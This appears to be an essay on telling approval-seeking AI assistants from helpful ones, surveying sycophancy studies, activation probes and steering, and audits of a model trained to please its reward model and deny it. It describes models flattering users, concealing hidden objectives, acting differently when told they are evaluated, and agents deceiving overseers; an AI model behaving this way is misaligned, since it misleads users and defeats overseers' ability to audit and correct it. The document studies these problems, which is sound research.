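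Mentioning an observer is a reliable test only if the assistant knows what the observer likes. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a game that tests whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models killed 19% of the animals under the normal instructions and 10% when told that this was an evaluation. A Haiku model showed no significant change. When the instructions said that the treatment of animals would be scored, both killed fewer than 1%. A tester who only tells an assistant that someone is watching could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about approval. Observation can also change the style of an answer without changing its substance. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models used the most varied vocabulary when the prompt described people evaluating them, and somewhat less varied vocabulary when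 it said that nobody was monitoring.

### Experiments that change the person addressed

In the closest existing experiment with assistants, the user always reads the answer, but the conduct being judged is either the user's or someone else's. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, showed seven models 200 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", each presented once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as the user's own message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 94% of cases. In 27.7% of those cases, it no longer made that judgement when the post came from the user. The other models had higher rates, up to 46.3% for a Llama model. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer.

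Li and colleagues also told the models that the user had recently been in a particular mood, such as sad, lonely or happy. This made most of the models hold back more criticism, especially when the user was described as lonely or distressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more sycophantic by 17 to 25 percentage points on these posts.

Their measure comes from ingratiation theory, an account of how people win a target's approval, and they count the gap between the two answers as sycophancy. But a wish to comfort would explain the gap just as well as a wish for approval, and it explains the effect of loneliness somewhat better. The prompts also differed, because the narrator version asked for an evaluation while the user version contained only the post, with no question added by the researchers. The models may have left out some criticism because nobody asked for it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025)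 reports a related effect, in which models endorsed a conflicting answer more often when a user raised it in conversation than when they judged both answers side by side.

A prompt that mentions no person is a useful check on such results. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open models on questions they had first answered correctly. When asked only to double-check, the models switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time. When the prompt repeated a wrong answer six times and attributed it to a panel of experts, they switched 79.4% of the time. The same six lines with no speaker produced a rate of 66.5%, so most of the increase did not depend on deference to experts. Attributing the lines to numbered "persons" lowered the rate to 57.4%.

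So most of the effect didn't depend on having someone to defer to. Hu and Qu studied pressure from peers and experts, not users, and larger models may behave differently, but a tester can use the same method. In the earlier check, one prompt attributed the claim about the seats to the owner and another attributed it to a stranger. A third could state the claim without attributing it to anyone.

### How much the answers can settle

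Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its choices, has long faced this kind of difficulty. As *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes, infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, an assistant might value being asked about cafés, whatever it answers. This adds the same amount to the reward for every reply, so it doesn't affect which reply the assistant chooses, just as Purple's opinion makes no difference when Purple is away.

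*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a more encouraging theorem. Suppose we know how the agent's actions affect the world and how much it discounts the future, and it chooses according to a formula much like the one for Ann's phrases. Then its choices determine its rewards, except for an amount that depends only on the situation. We could then work out how much more an assistant values a warning than praise for a given plan, but not how much of that difference comes from approval and how much from benefit. For that we need situations where approval and benefit vary separately.

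Uncertainty about an assistant's beliefs also affects these weights, because behaviour only partly reveals what an agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem. If the assistant in the fixed-rating example hadn't believed that the rating was fixed, it might have kept praising the plan just as often, and the same calculation would have put the weight on approval at zero.

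## Looking inside the model

We can't tell from a transcript whether an assistant believed its rating was fixed. But a language model is a program, so anyone who has a copy can record the calculations behind a reply, alter them and run the same conversation again. The record might show whether the assistant took the fixed rating seriously or noticed the problem with the seats, but it is less clear that the record could show what the assistant was aiming at.

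A model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues studied models' assumptions about users with linear probes, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results to get a score. They also steered the models by adding a direction, which is another list of numbers, to the activations. If a probe predicts flattery, the activations contain information related to flattery. The direction can also affect what the model writes if adding it changes how much the model flatters.

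Finding a direction can be as simple as a subtraction:

direction = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

Suppose a model has only two activations. They average (3, 1) when it flatters and (1, 2) when it doesn't, and subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A new reply with activations (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 7, while one with (1, 1) scores 1 and looks less like flattery. Adding (2, −1) to the activations should make the model flatter more. The direction's meaning depends on which replies went into the two averages.

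### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this subtraction to test whether a model processes sycophantic agreement differently from honest agreement. Simulated users made claims about arithmetic and simple facts, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, agreeing with a wrong claim looked almost the same as agreeing with a right one. By the middle layers the two had separate directions, and the researchers could use a score to tell them apart almost perfectly. Praise had its own direction almost from the first layer.

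Steering also affected the behaviours separately. Pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest change in honest agreement or praise averaged about one point. The push rarely made the model contradict users who were right, as a general push towards falsehood should have, so the direction does not seem to simply represent falsehood.

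When a model agrees with a mistake it could have corrected, its activations can differ from those in genuine agreement, even if it says "yes, that's right" in both cases. That difference could help rule out that an assistant praised the café plan because it missed the flaw. It doesn't reveal a motive, because the researchers defined sycophantic agreement only as repeating a claim that the model could have corrected.

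Anthropic's persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automate the subtraction so that developers can monitor sycophancy and turn it up or down. The method treats sycophancy as a single trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this can work even if agreement and praise are separate, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour, so pushing along it shifts several at once. But a developer who suppresses only agreement with false claims may leave the praise untouched. This matters for the café because *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most sycophantic praise is about what the user has produced.

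A direction can also capture more than the trait it is named for. The "sycophancy" direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) represented agreement in general. Steering against it under a neutral prompt cut the model's agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30%. A tester who relied on such a direction might see it activate on honest praise of the good café plan and wrongly conclude that the assistant was flattering the owner.

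Even a direction with an apparently clear meaning can have unexpected effects. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studied patterns in Claude's activations that correspond to emotions. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy. So an assistant might flatter the café owner because it has slipped into a warm manner, rather than to get a high rating. But artificially activating a pattern doesn't show that it causes flattery in ordinary conversations.

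### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for something closer to motives. They distinguished agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. If a probe could tell these apart in an ordinary assistant, it would bring us much closer to answering the question about the café.

The study used 948 invented situations in which someone feels pressure to agree. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private concerns about her treatment. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had to respond as a person with a given character. The approval-seeking character was charming and would change position for social advantage. The other characters valued harmony, feared a backlash, or gave balanced and honest responses.

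The answers were hard to tell apart. Another model read them and tried to name the character behind each one, with a deliberately blunt character as a fifth option. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised 72% of the approval-seeking answers but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones, which it usually mistook for warm ones. But linear probes on Gemma's activations separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onward, the earliest layer the researchers examined.

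This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the probe could have succeeded by recognising which of four fixed character descriptions was in the prompt. The judge had only the answer, whereas the probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before Gemma had written anything. By then Gemma had processed the description, and each character's description was the same in all 948 situations.

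The researchers addressed this with 80 new situations that came without a character description. At layer 18, a probe trained on these identified the correct mode in 58 of the 60 situations that weren't neutral (96.7%). But each mode had its own kind of situation: someone vulnerable wanted reassurance, a promotion or recognition was on offer, or someone hostile threatened a confrontation. A probe that detected an angry person in the story would do well at identifying conflict avoidance, whatever Gemma was inclined to do.

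A harder test is to train the probe on the character descriptions and then use it on the situations without them. At layer 18 it scored 35%, about the same as guessing. After the researchers corrected for a constant shift that the descriptions caused, it scored 58% at that layer and 82% at layer 22. The two sets of activations evidently have something in common, but that could still be subject matter, since the approval-seeking description and the situations meant to bring out approval seeking both mention recognition and belonging.

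Steering also gave a mixed result. Adding eight of the approval-seeking directions to a run with the neutral character reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour that the full description produced. The equivalent figures were 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance, though both varied widely between situations. Removing a mode's directions from a run with the description had little effect. On a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of wiping out the whole layer, no mode scored above 0.07.

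The model apparently holds the same information in several places, so it can do without any one of them. If an assistant still praises the café plan after a tester deletes its "approval" direction, the tester therefore can't conclude that it wasn't seeking approval. Gemma also behaved much as before after the deletion, even though it had explicit instructions to seek approval.

None of this shows which motive an ordinary assistant has, because the researchers induced all three with prompts or situations. Their one piece of evidence about the default is that, in 84.7% of situations, the activations for the neutral character were closer to conflict avoidance than to the other two modes. They conclude that RLHF may make models avoid conflict more than seek approval. I doubt that the result supports this. The neutral activations formed a cluster completely separate from all three modes, so being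 nearest to conflict avoidance doesn't show that the neutral character was avoiding conflict. The neutral character also had instructions to be honest. And the study had no mode for a mistaken attempt to help, which is the main alternative to approval seeking as an explanation of the café case.

### A model trained to please its reward model

Researchers can test their methods more convincingly on a model whose aim they chose themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek the approval of its reward model and to conceal this, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a later collection of models for testing such methods.

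Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 fictional preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, population figures after the names of countries, and film recommendations. They then trained it on pairs of replies in which the better-scoring reply catered to more of these preferences. Finally, they trained it to deny, when questioned, that it aimed to cater to them.

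The researchers left five of the preferences out of the second stage. The model had learned about them from the documents but had never been rewarded for catering to them, yet it catered to them more often after that stage. A collection of separate habits wouldn't explain this, because no reward had strengthened these five. The documents alone don't explain it either, since a version that learned from the same documents but then only imitated high-scoring replies generalised less well. The simplest description is that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. This behavioural evidence of an approval goal is much better than a probe with a suggestive name.

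Questioning the finished model revealed almost nothing. In the original study, auditors could sometimes get round its denials by having it write the user's next message, which revealed something about the preferences in 1.2% of samples, or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, which did so in 11.4%. Both methods essentially failed on the replication.

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the model inserted a population figure, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These behaviors have little in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. The feature was also active on the documents describing these preferences, but it responded to chemistry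 and other technical writing too. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

Two later methods extracted more information from the replicated model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that switches on after the model replies and reviews the reply using the model's own activations. The table shows how each reviewer did on replies that catered to the invented preferences and on ones that did not.

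| Reviewer | Catering replies detected | Clean replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama could only detect replies that looked odd. The add-on often identified the preference involved, although its own training contained no examples of these preferences, so it must have used what the model had learned from the documents.

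*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the model's word predictions before and after training to find words that training made more likely. It recovered several individual preferences and their common theme, because "AI" was among the top results.

These successes may not carry over to an assistant that gradually learned to seek approval. The audited model had learned from documents describing what its judge liked, and the add-on could report what they contained. An assistant trained on millions of ratings might have a strong tendency to please without having learned anything so explicit that an add-on could report. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise warn in *AuditBench* that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

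*AuditBench* also gives some idea of how much these tools help when nobody knows the answer in advance. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, and didn't look inside the target.

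Tools that used activations helped somewhat on the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, they made the investigator slightly less successful. One model's hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, much as a model seeking approval might favour the people who judge it. None of the tools that looked inside the model helped expose this behaviour, but having the target write users' messages did, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

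A stronger investigator might make better use of the internal evidence, since Haiku 4.5 is far from today's best models and often ignored or misread what its tools returned. But its task was also easier than ours, because it only had to describe a behaviour, and "it always flatters the user" counted as a complete answer.

### Where the labels come from

To train a probe for approval seeking, a researcher needs examples of a model seeking approval and examples of a model trying to help. Sorting the examples means deciding what the model's goal was in each case, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem for deception detectors, which need examples of models that really intend to deceive.

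Vennemeyer and colleagues avoided it by using labels that anyone can check with arithmetic, but those labels don't cover motives. Jain and colleagues did label motives, based on the characters that Gemma had to play. How a model plays a character is a poor guide to its own aims. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a common test of dishonesty in which it plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Similarly, when Gemma plays an approval-seeker, it may only be doing what the researcher asked, and the activations labelled "approval seeking" would then come from a model that was following instructions.

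Training a model to have a motive doesn't prove that it has one, because training might instill only a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one can watch what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers who train a goal or belief into a model must still check for it as they would in any other model. For the model that pleased its reward model, the five preferences left out of training provided that check. The label "approval seeking" is fairly secure for that model because its behaviour had already supported it.

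There may also be no single component to label. A chess program might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can plan around this tendency even if no part of the program represents discovered attacks and it finds each one by searching through possible moves. An assistant could likewise please people in many different ways, with no common component that a probe could find, and "it seeks approval" might still be the best way to predict what it will do.

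This possibility matters most to someone who thinks a real goal must have its own representation inside the system. For an interpretivist, good predictions are enough to attribute a goal, and internal evidence helps predict behavior in untested cases. On both views, a direction can be labeled an approval goal without being one.

### Using behaviour and internals together

One reply to the labelling problem is to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using a task whose goal they had set. A small OpenAI model had to reach a target square on a grid with walls. When it took a wrong turn, it might have been heading for something else or been wrong about where the target was. The researchers therefore trained probes to recover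 the model's rough map of the grid from its activations. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map, so the map can help to explain errors that would otherwise suggest the model wasn't pursuing the target.

The model's behaviour also showed that something besides the target was attracting it, which a map of the target wouldn't reveal. When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

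A tester could take the same approach to the café, starting with the assistant's beliefs, which are easier to check than its goals. Suppose the assistant has praised the owner's plan, and we think it equally likely that it noticed the seating problem or missed it. The tester shows it many flawed plans from investors, who would welcome bad news, and trains a probe to distinguish the cases where it goes on to point out the flaw from those where it doesn't. Say the probe gives a high reading in 90% of the cases where the assistant points out the flaw and 15% of the others (these numbers are invented). A high reading on the owner's plan then makes the odds 6 to 1 that the assistant noticed the problem, a probability of about 86%.

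The tester should run another check on behaviour before accepting that figure, because a probe trained on investors may not work on owners. Jain and colleagues' probe was little better than guessing when they first moved it to a new kind of prompt. If the assistant noticed the flaw and kept quiet to protect its rating, fixing the rating should add more warnings on plans with high readings than on plans with low ones. If the increase is about the same for both, either the probe or the explanation is wrong.

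A second probe could test for the belief that this owner needs comfort more than criticism. After one flattering answer, the earlier calculation gave 8% to an aim at benefit, 48% to an aim at approval and 45% to an aim at benefit with a mistaken belief about what owners want. Suppose the probe finds no sign of that belief. We can again invent the chances of this result, say 90% if the assistant aims at benefit without the mistaken belief, 50% if it aims at approval and 10% if it aims at benefit with the mistaken belief. Multiplying and rescaling as before gives 20%, 67% and 13%. An aim at approval is now clearly the most likely of the three, and reaching this result did not require labeling any activation "approval seeking".

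The weak point is the 50%, which is a guess about how often an approval-seeking assistant would also believe that the owner needs comfort. What wins approval can shape such beliefs. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings justified its worst advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If approval-seekers pick up the belief 90% of the time, finding no sign of it barely favours approval-seeking over a mistaken belief. The tester would then have to go back to behaviour and check whether the belief changes with the evidence about the owner or only with the likely rating.

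## How the alignment verdict depends on the goal attributed

Behavioural tests and probes may not settle which of several goals an assistant has, and how much that matters depends on what each goal implies. Suppose an assistant reviews 200 sound business plans in a month, explains correctly why each one is sound, and gets good ratings. All 200 reviews are consistent with four goals: answering as asked, winning the owners' approval, benefiting the owners, and giving the answers that would have scored well in training.

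Christiano defines an assistant as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. The operator here is the owner, who wants the business to survive. The table shows the verdict for each goal under this definition.

| Goal attributed | Verdict | Prediction for the bad café plan |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as asked | Aligned as far as the request covers what the owner wants | A warning if the owner asks for a review, but only a calendar if the owner asks for a marketing calendar |
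| Winning the owner's approval | Not aligned | Encouragement, with the seats left out |
| Benefiting the owner | Aligned | A warning whatever the owner asks for, unless the assistant misses the flaw |
| Scoring well in training | Not aligned | A warning if the graders would have done the division, otherwise praise |

"Not aligned" may sound harsh for an assistant that gave 200 people correct advice, but the definition judges what it was trying to do.

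The same reply usually earns both the owner's approval and a high training score. But different replies do so when the owner clearly wants praise for something with a flaw that graders would catch. An assistant that wants the owner's approval then gives the praise, while one that wants a high score warns about the flaw.

The verdict also depends on what the operator wants. A company that wanted only good ratings from its assistant would have to call the approval-seeking one aligned with the company, even if many of its users' cafés failed.

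Even with the operator settled, a verdict on motive can be a poor forecast of what the next owner will hear. The last calculation gave 20% to an aim at benefit, 67% to an aim at approval and 13% to an aim at benefit with a mistaken belief that owners want comfort. Both benefit explanations count as aligned, so the assistant is aligned with probability 33%. Using the earlier chances of a frank answer (0.9, 0.2 and 0.25), the next owner with a bad plan gets a warning with probability

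0.2 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35

If we swap the last two probabilities, so that the mistaken belief has 67% and approval 13%, the probability that the assistant is aligned rises to 87%, but the chance of a warning rises only to 37%. The owner is hardly better off, but the developer benefits because a mistaken belief should be easier to correct than a wish to be liked.

### Which goal serves which

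An assistant that cares about both approval and benefit may or may not be aligned, depending on which it pursues for the sake of the other. It is aligned if it treats the user's thanks as a sign that its advice was useful. If a user thanks it for bad advice out of politeness, it may wrongly conclude that the advice helped, but it is still aiming at the user's benefit. An assistant that gives good advice in order to be thanked isn't aligned, even in a month when all its advice was good.

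Some invented numbers show how long the good advice would last. As before, owners rate praise for the bad plan 4.3 out of 5 and the warning 3.7. Suppose that an owner who later connects the outcome with the advice revises the rating, taking off 2.7 points for false praise or adding 0.3 for a warning. If *r* is the chance that the owner makes the connection, the expected final ratings are

praise: 4.3 − 2.7*r*

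warning: 3.7 + 0.3*r*

These are equal when *r* is 0.2, so an assistant that wants thanks will warn only the owners who have more than a one in five chance of working out where the advice went wrong. It will praise the rest, who are probably the ones who most needed a warning, whereas an assistant that wants the café to do well will warn every owner.

If every owner in the record had a good accountant, *r* would be high throughout and the two assistants would have identical records. A developer could also raise *r* by showing owners how earlier advice turned out. That would protect a lot of people, but the thanks-seeking assistant's good conduct would then depend on this safeguard, and would end for any owner the safeguard didn't reach.

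### Cooks, doctors and flatterers

People have distinguished between pleasing others and doing them good since at least the fourth century BC. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, from that century, Socrates says that rhetoric is a knack for producing gratification and pleasure rather than an art, and he calls it a branch of flattery.

He explains this by saying that the body and the soul can each be in good condition or merely seem to be. Gymnastics and medicine maintain the real condition of the body, and legislation and justice that of the soul. Each of the four has an imitation that is a form of flattery: self-adornment imitates gymnastics, cookery imitates medicine, sophistry imitates legislation, and rhetoric imitates justice. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body. If children, or men as foolish as children, had to judge whether a cook or a doctor understood food better,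 the doctor would starve.

Socrates has two complaints about flatterers. They aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best, and they can't explain the nature of what they offer, so they can't say why anything works. Someone could gain that knowledge and still have the wrong aim, as a cook would who studied nutrition in order to keep customers alive and paying.

Socrates also tells Polus that orators and despots have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do what they think best and not what they wish. Polus finds this absurd, but it makes more sense if we consider a café owner who signs a ruinous lease. The owner does what seems best but wishes for a business that lasts.

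Later in the dialogue, Socrates predicts that if anyone ever takes him to court, he will be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook will tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter things, whereas the cook used to stuff them with treats. If the doctor truthfully replies that he did it all for their health, the children will only protest more loudly. They know what both men did but are mistaken about what is good for them, so more evidence about the doctor's conduct wouldn't help him. Cotra's eight-year-old has the same problem, and also has to choose among job applicants who may all behave alike.

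In *Of agreeableness*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes people who praise everything and never object, because they think they ought to avoid giving pain. He calls such a person obsequious if he simply aims to please, and a flatterer if he does it for money or something worth money. Nobody could tell the two apart at dinner, but if the host goes bankrupt, the flatterer should lose interest while the obsequious man keeps praising him.

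It isn't obvious where an assistant belongs in Aristotle's scheme, because it earns no money. If training rewarded whatever kept people subscribing, the company made the profit, and the assistant itself may be merely obsequious. But Aristotle's obsequious man isn't quite an approval-seeker, since a person can hate hurting others without caring much whether they like him.

Aristotle puts the cross and contentious man, who objects to everything, at the opposite extreme. The good character between the two has no name, though it resembles friendliness without the affection. Someone with this character prefers to give pleasure and is reluctant to cause pain, but won't go along with a pleasure that would seriously discredit or injure the person seeking it. He will also cause a slight pain now for the sake of a great pleasure later, as someone does when giving a kind warning about the seats.

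### Plutarch's tests

Around AD 100, the Greek writer Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*. He worries about the sober, busy flatterer who never seems to flatter. He compares separating this man from a friend to cleaning wheat of wild seeds of the same size and shape, which is hard because a sieve either keeps both or lets both through. A friend can be pleasant too, so pleasantness doesn't prove flattery. Plutarch compares the flatterer's pleasantness to perfume, which exists only to please, and the friend's to a medicine that happens to smell nice.

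He proposes a good many tests. Several of them would make sense to someone testing an assistant:

- Reverse your own opinion and see whether he reverses his. A flatterer agrees that he never liked the man you have just criticised, and then agrees again when you praise him.
- Offer absurd advice or make senseless corrections to his work. If he calls everything excellent, he is flattering you.
- Look at what he criticises. Asked about a wretched piece of writing, a flatterer complains about the rough paper and the careless copyist.
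- See whether he does you good without letting you know. The philosopher Arcesilaus, visiting a poor and sick man called Apelles, slipped some money under the pillow while straightening it.
- Watch how he treats your other friends. A flatterer keeps them away, like the bad painter of cockerels who had his servant chase real ones from the canvas.

Plutarch knew that a skilled flatterer could pass some of these tests by imitating frankness, which people take for the language of friendship. He may even scold to please, like the flatterer who accused the emperor Tiberius in the Senate of wearing himself out for the public good. The reversed opinion and the absurd advice work only while the flatterer doesn't notice the trick. Once he does, he can please you by holding his ground, much as an assistant can please a tester by warning about an obviously hopeless plan.

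Secret kindness is harder to fake, because a flatterer gains nothing from a favour that nobody discovers. But Apelles's servant found the money, and Apelles guessed at once who had left it, which is how the story reached Plutarch. We only hear about hidden favours that were discovered, and a patient flatterer could do a favour in secret, expecting someone to find out.

The test about other friends may be the easiest to use on an assistant. A tester can see whether it suggests asking an accountant to check the plan, and the customer forecast in particular. An assistant that praised the plan to win approval has a reason not to suggest this, since the accountant will probably find the problem with the seats. A stock line about consulting a professional shouldn't count, because an assistant may add one to everything.

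### Whether anything is left to disagree about

One view is that calling an assistant a flatterer means nothing if seeking the user's approval and seeking the user's benefit would lead it to give the same reply in every situation it will ever meet. Users would be no worse off with the approval-seeking assistant, and a developer would have no reason to treat the two differently.

Critics reply that nobody is ever in a position to know this. A tester knows only that the goals agreed in the situations tested. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen conversations include none in which the two goals call for different replies. The highest rate *p* of such conversations that this leaves reasonably possible, at the usual 95% level, solves

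(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.003. With a million conversations a day, that is up to 3,000 a day in which the motive could matter. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble the tested ones, which stops being true when the developer gives the assistant access to the owner's bank account. And the rare cases can be the expensive ones. If 1 conversation in 10,000 costs somebody £30,000, that averages £3 for every conversation the assistant has, including the ones about recipes.

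Much of this dispute is between two claims that may both be true. Goals that agree in every situation that will arise may be equivalent for practical purposes, and agreement in the tested situations may still be weak evidence that the goals will agree in the rest. The two sides do disagree about situations that could arise but never will. Suppose an assistant would praise a café owner's bad plan if the owner were leaving the country and would never hear how the café did, but no such owner ever turns up. On the practical view, nothing was wrong with the assistant. The critics think it was seeking approval all along and avoided giving such praise only because the situation never arose.

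Interpretivists, who attribute goals on the basis of behaviour, can agree with the critics about the watchman, because a good interpretation has to cover a wide range of circumstances, which can include ones that never occur. But they deny that two assistants could respond alike in every possible situation and still have different goals.

An opponent might say that one of those assistants calculates expected ratings and the other calculates the owner's expected losses, and that this could matter a great deal if the developer later retrained them both. But retraining is one more situation in which they could respond differently. If retraining would leave them different, then they didn't respond alike in every possible situation, and if it would leave them the same, it's hard to see what a developer should fear from one and not from the other. This answer is strong on practical grounds, though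 it stretches "behaviour" to include almost anything one could find out about a system.

Interpretivists have difficulty when different interpretations fit equally well, and McGregor and colleagues showed that many combinations of goal and belief can fit the same behaviour. Preferring the simpler interpretation will settle some of these cases. To keep saying that an assistant wants approval after it has warned the owner who is emigrating, we have to add that it believes the owner will somehow hear the news. If it also warns an owner who thanks everybody for everything, we have to add another odd belief. If we say instead that it wants to benefit the owner, we can predict both warnings without adding anything. But simplicity may not settle every case, and Dennett and Davidson accepted that there may then be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

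An assistant's goal can also be indeterminate because its behaviour follows no goal closely. Suppose it warns the owner or praises the plan depending on whether the message ends with "right?", as Parikh found with yes-or-no answers about cats' names. Neither the goal of approval nor the goal of benefit predicts this behaviour well. More testing can reveal a consistent response that nobody has yet seen, but it can't reveal a goal the assistant doesn't have. Without such a goal, the a claim that the assistant is trying to do what the owner wants is neither true nor false, and by Christiano's definition the same applies to the claim that it is aligned. A tester can still report how often it warned people.

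### Approval as a target

Christiano himself once proposed building agents that aim at a kind of approval, though approval has so far looked like a bad thing for an assistant to want. His Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

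This differs from the owner's approval today because Hugh's rating is hypothetical. Arthur may suppose that Hugh has several hours, assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes a version in which the agent picks the action that its operator would consider good "upon reflection". If Hugh were the café owner, he would rate the warning above the praise after a few hours with the plan and a calculator, so Arthur would give the warning. Approval in this sense is close to what the informed owner would want.

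Christiano favors agents that aim at approval of their actions rather than at good results, mainly because he thinks their failures are easier to catch. An agent given a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem and resist correction. But if Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the approval-directed agent, only becomes a careless worker, and Hugh will probably notice. An approval-directed agent also leaves more decisions open, since it can change its own design or even its overseer if Hugh approves.

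The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh. In chess, it plays the moves Hugh would think are good, which are not always good. Christiano hoped to reduce this problem by having Hugh judge how Arthur explores possible moves instead of the final move, and by strengthening the overseer as the agent improved.

Hugh also has to rate sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to anything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Suppose instead that Hugh gives an unnecessary detour 0.995 (an invented number). The detour's expected rating is then

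0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.995

and Arthur goes round. A café owner who gives five stars to any advice that happened to work out makes the same mistake as Hugh's first method of rating, because it teaches an assistant to recommend gambles that usually pay.

An agent that wants high ratings might also look for actions that Hugh would overrate because he doesn't understand them. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Searching for such actions is one of those steps, and Hugh wouldn't approve of it.

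Whether anyone could build such an agent is a separate issue. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether an intelligent one could avoid internal goal-directed behaviour. He also warned against searching through possible agents by their outward performance alone, because an agent that won high ratings in the test cases might not do so in general, and the designer would have little control over its internal workings. He thought that kind of search was unlikely, but training a large network on ratings is uncomfortably close to it, so we can't assume that an assistant trained with RLHF has Arthur's advantages.

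Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of the training methods that Christiano proposed but thinks the idea behind them may be worth saving. His *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) builds on a discussion by Abram Demski. If an agent tries to maximise a person's later evaluation, it has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. The proposed solution is to have the person's present self evaluate the plan, because they would be appalled by a plan to brainwash them even if they would approve of it afterwards.

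Byrnes argues that human pride already works like this. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex considers this, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes him less likely to do it even if he is sure he wouldn't be caught. Byrnes attributes the good feeling of living up to such a standard to "Approval Reward", a drive he believes is built into the human brain. The drive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because he traces status-seeking to it too and admits that other motives may outweigh it.

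An assistant built this way would consider whether the café owner would approve of its reply if the owner could see the whole plan, including the part about keeping quiet. If it gave the warning because that fully informed owner would approve, it would be acting on a wish for approval and still trying to do what the owner wants. It would be a mistake to call it unaligned just because its goal is described in terms of approval.

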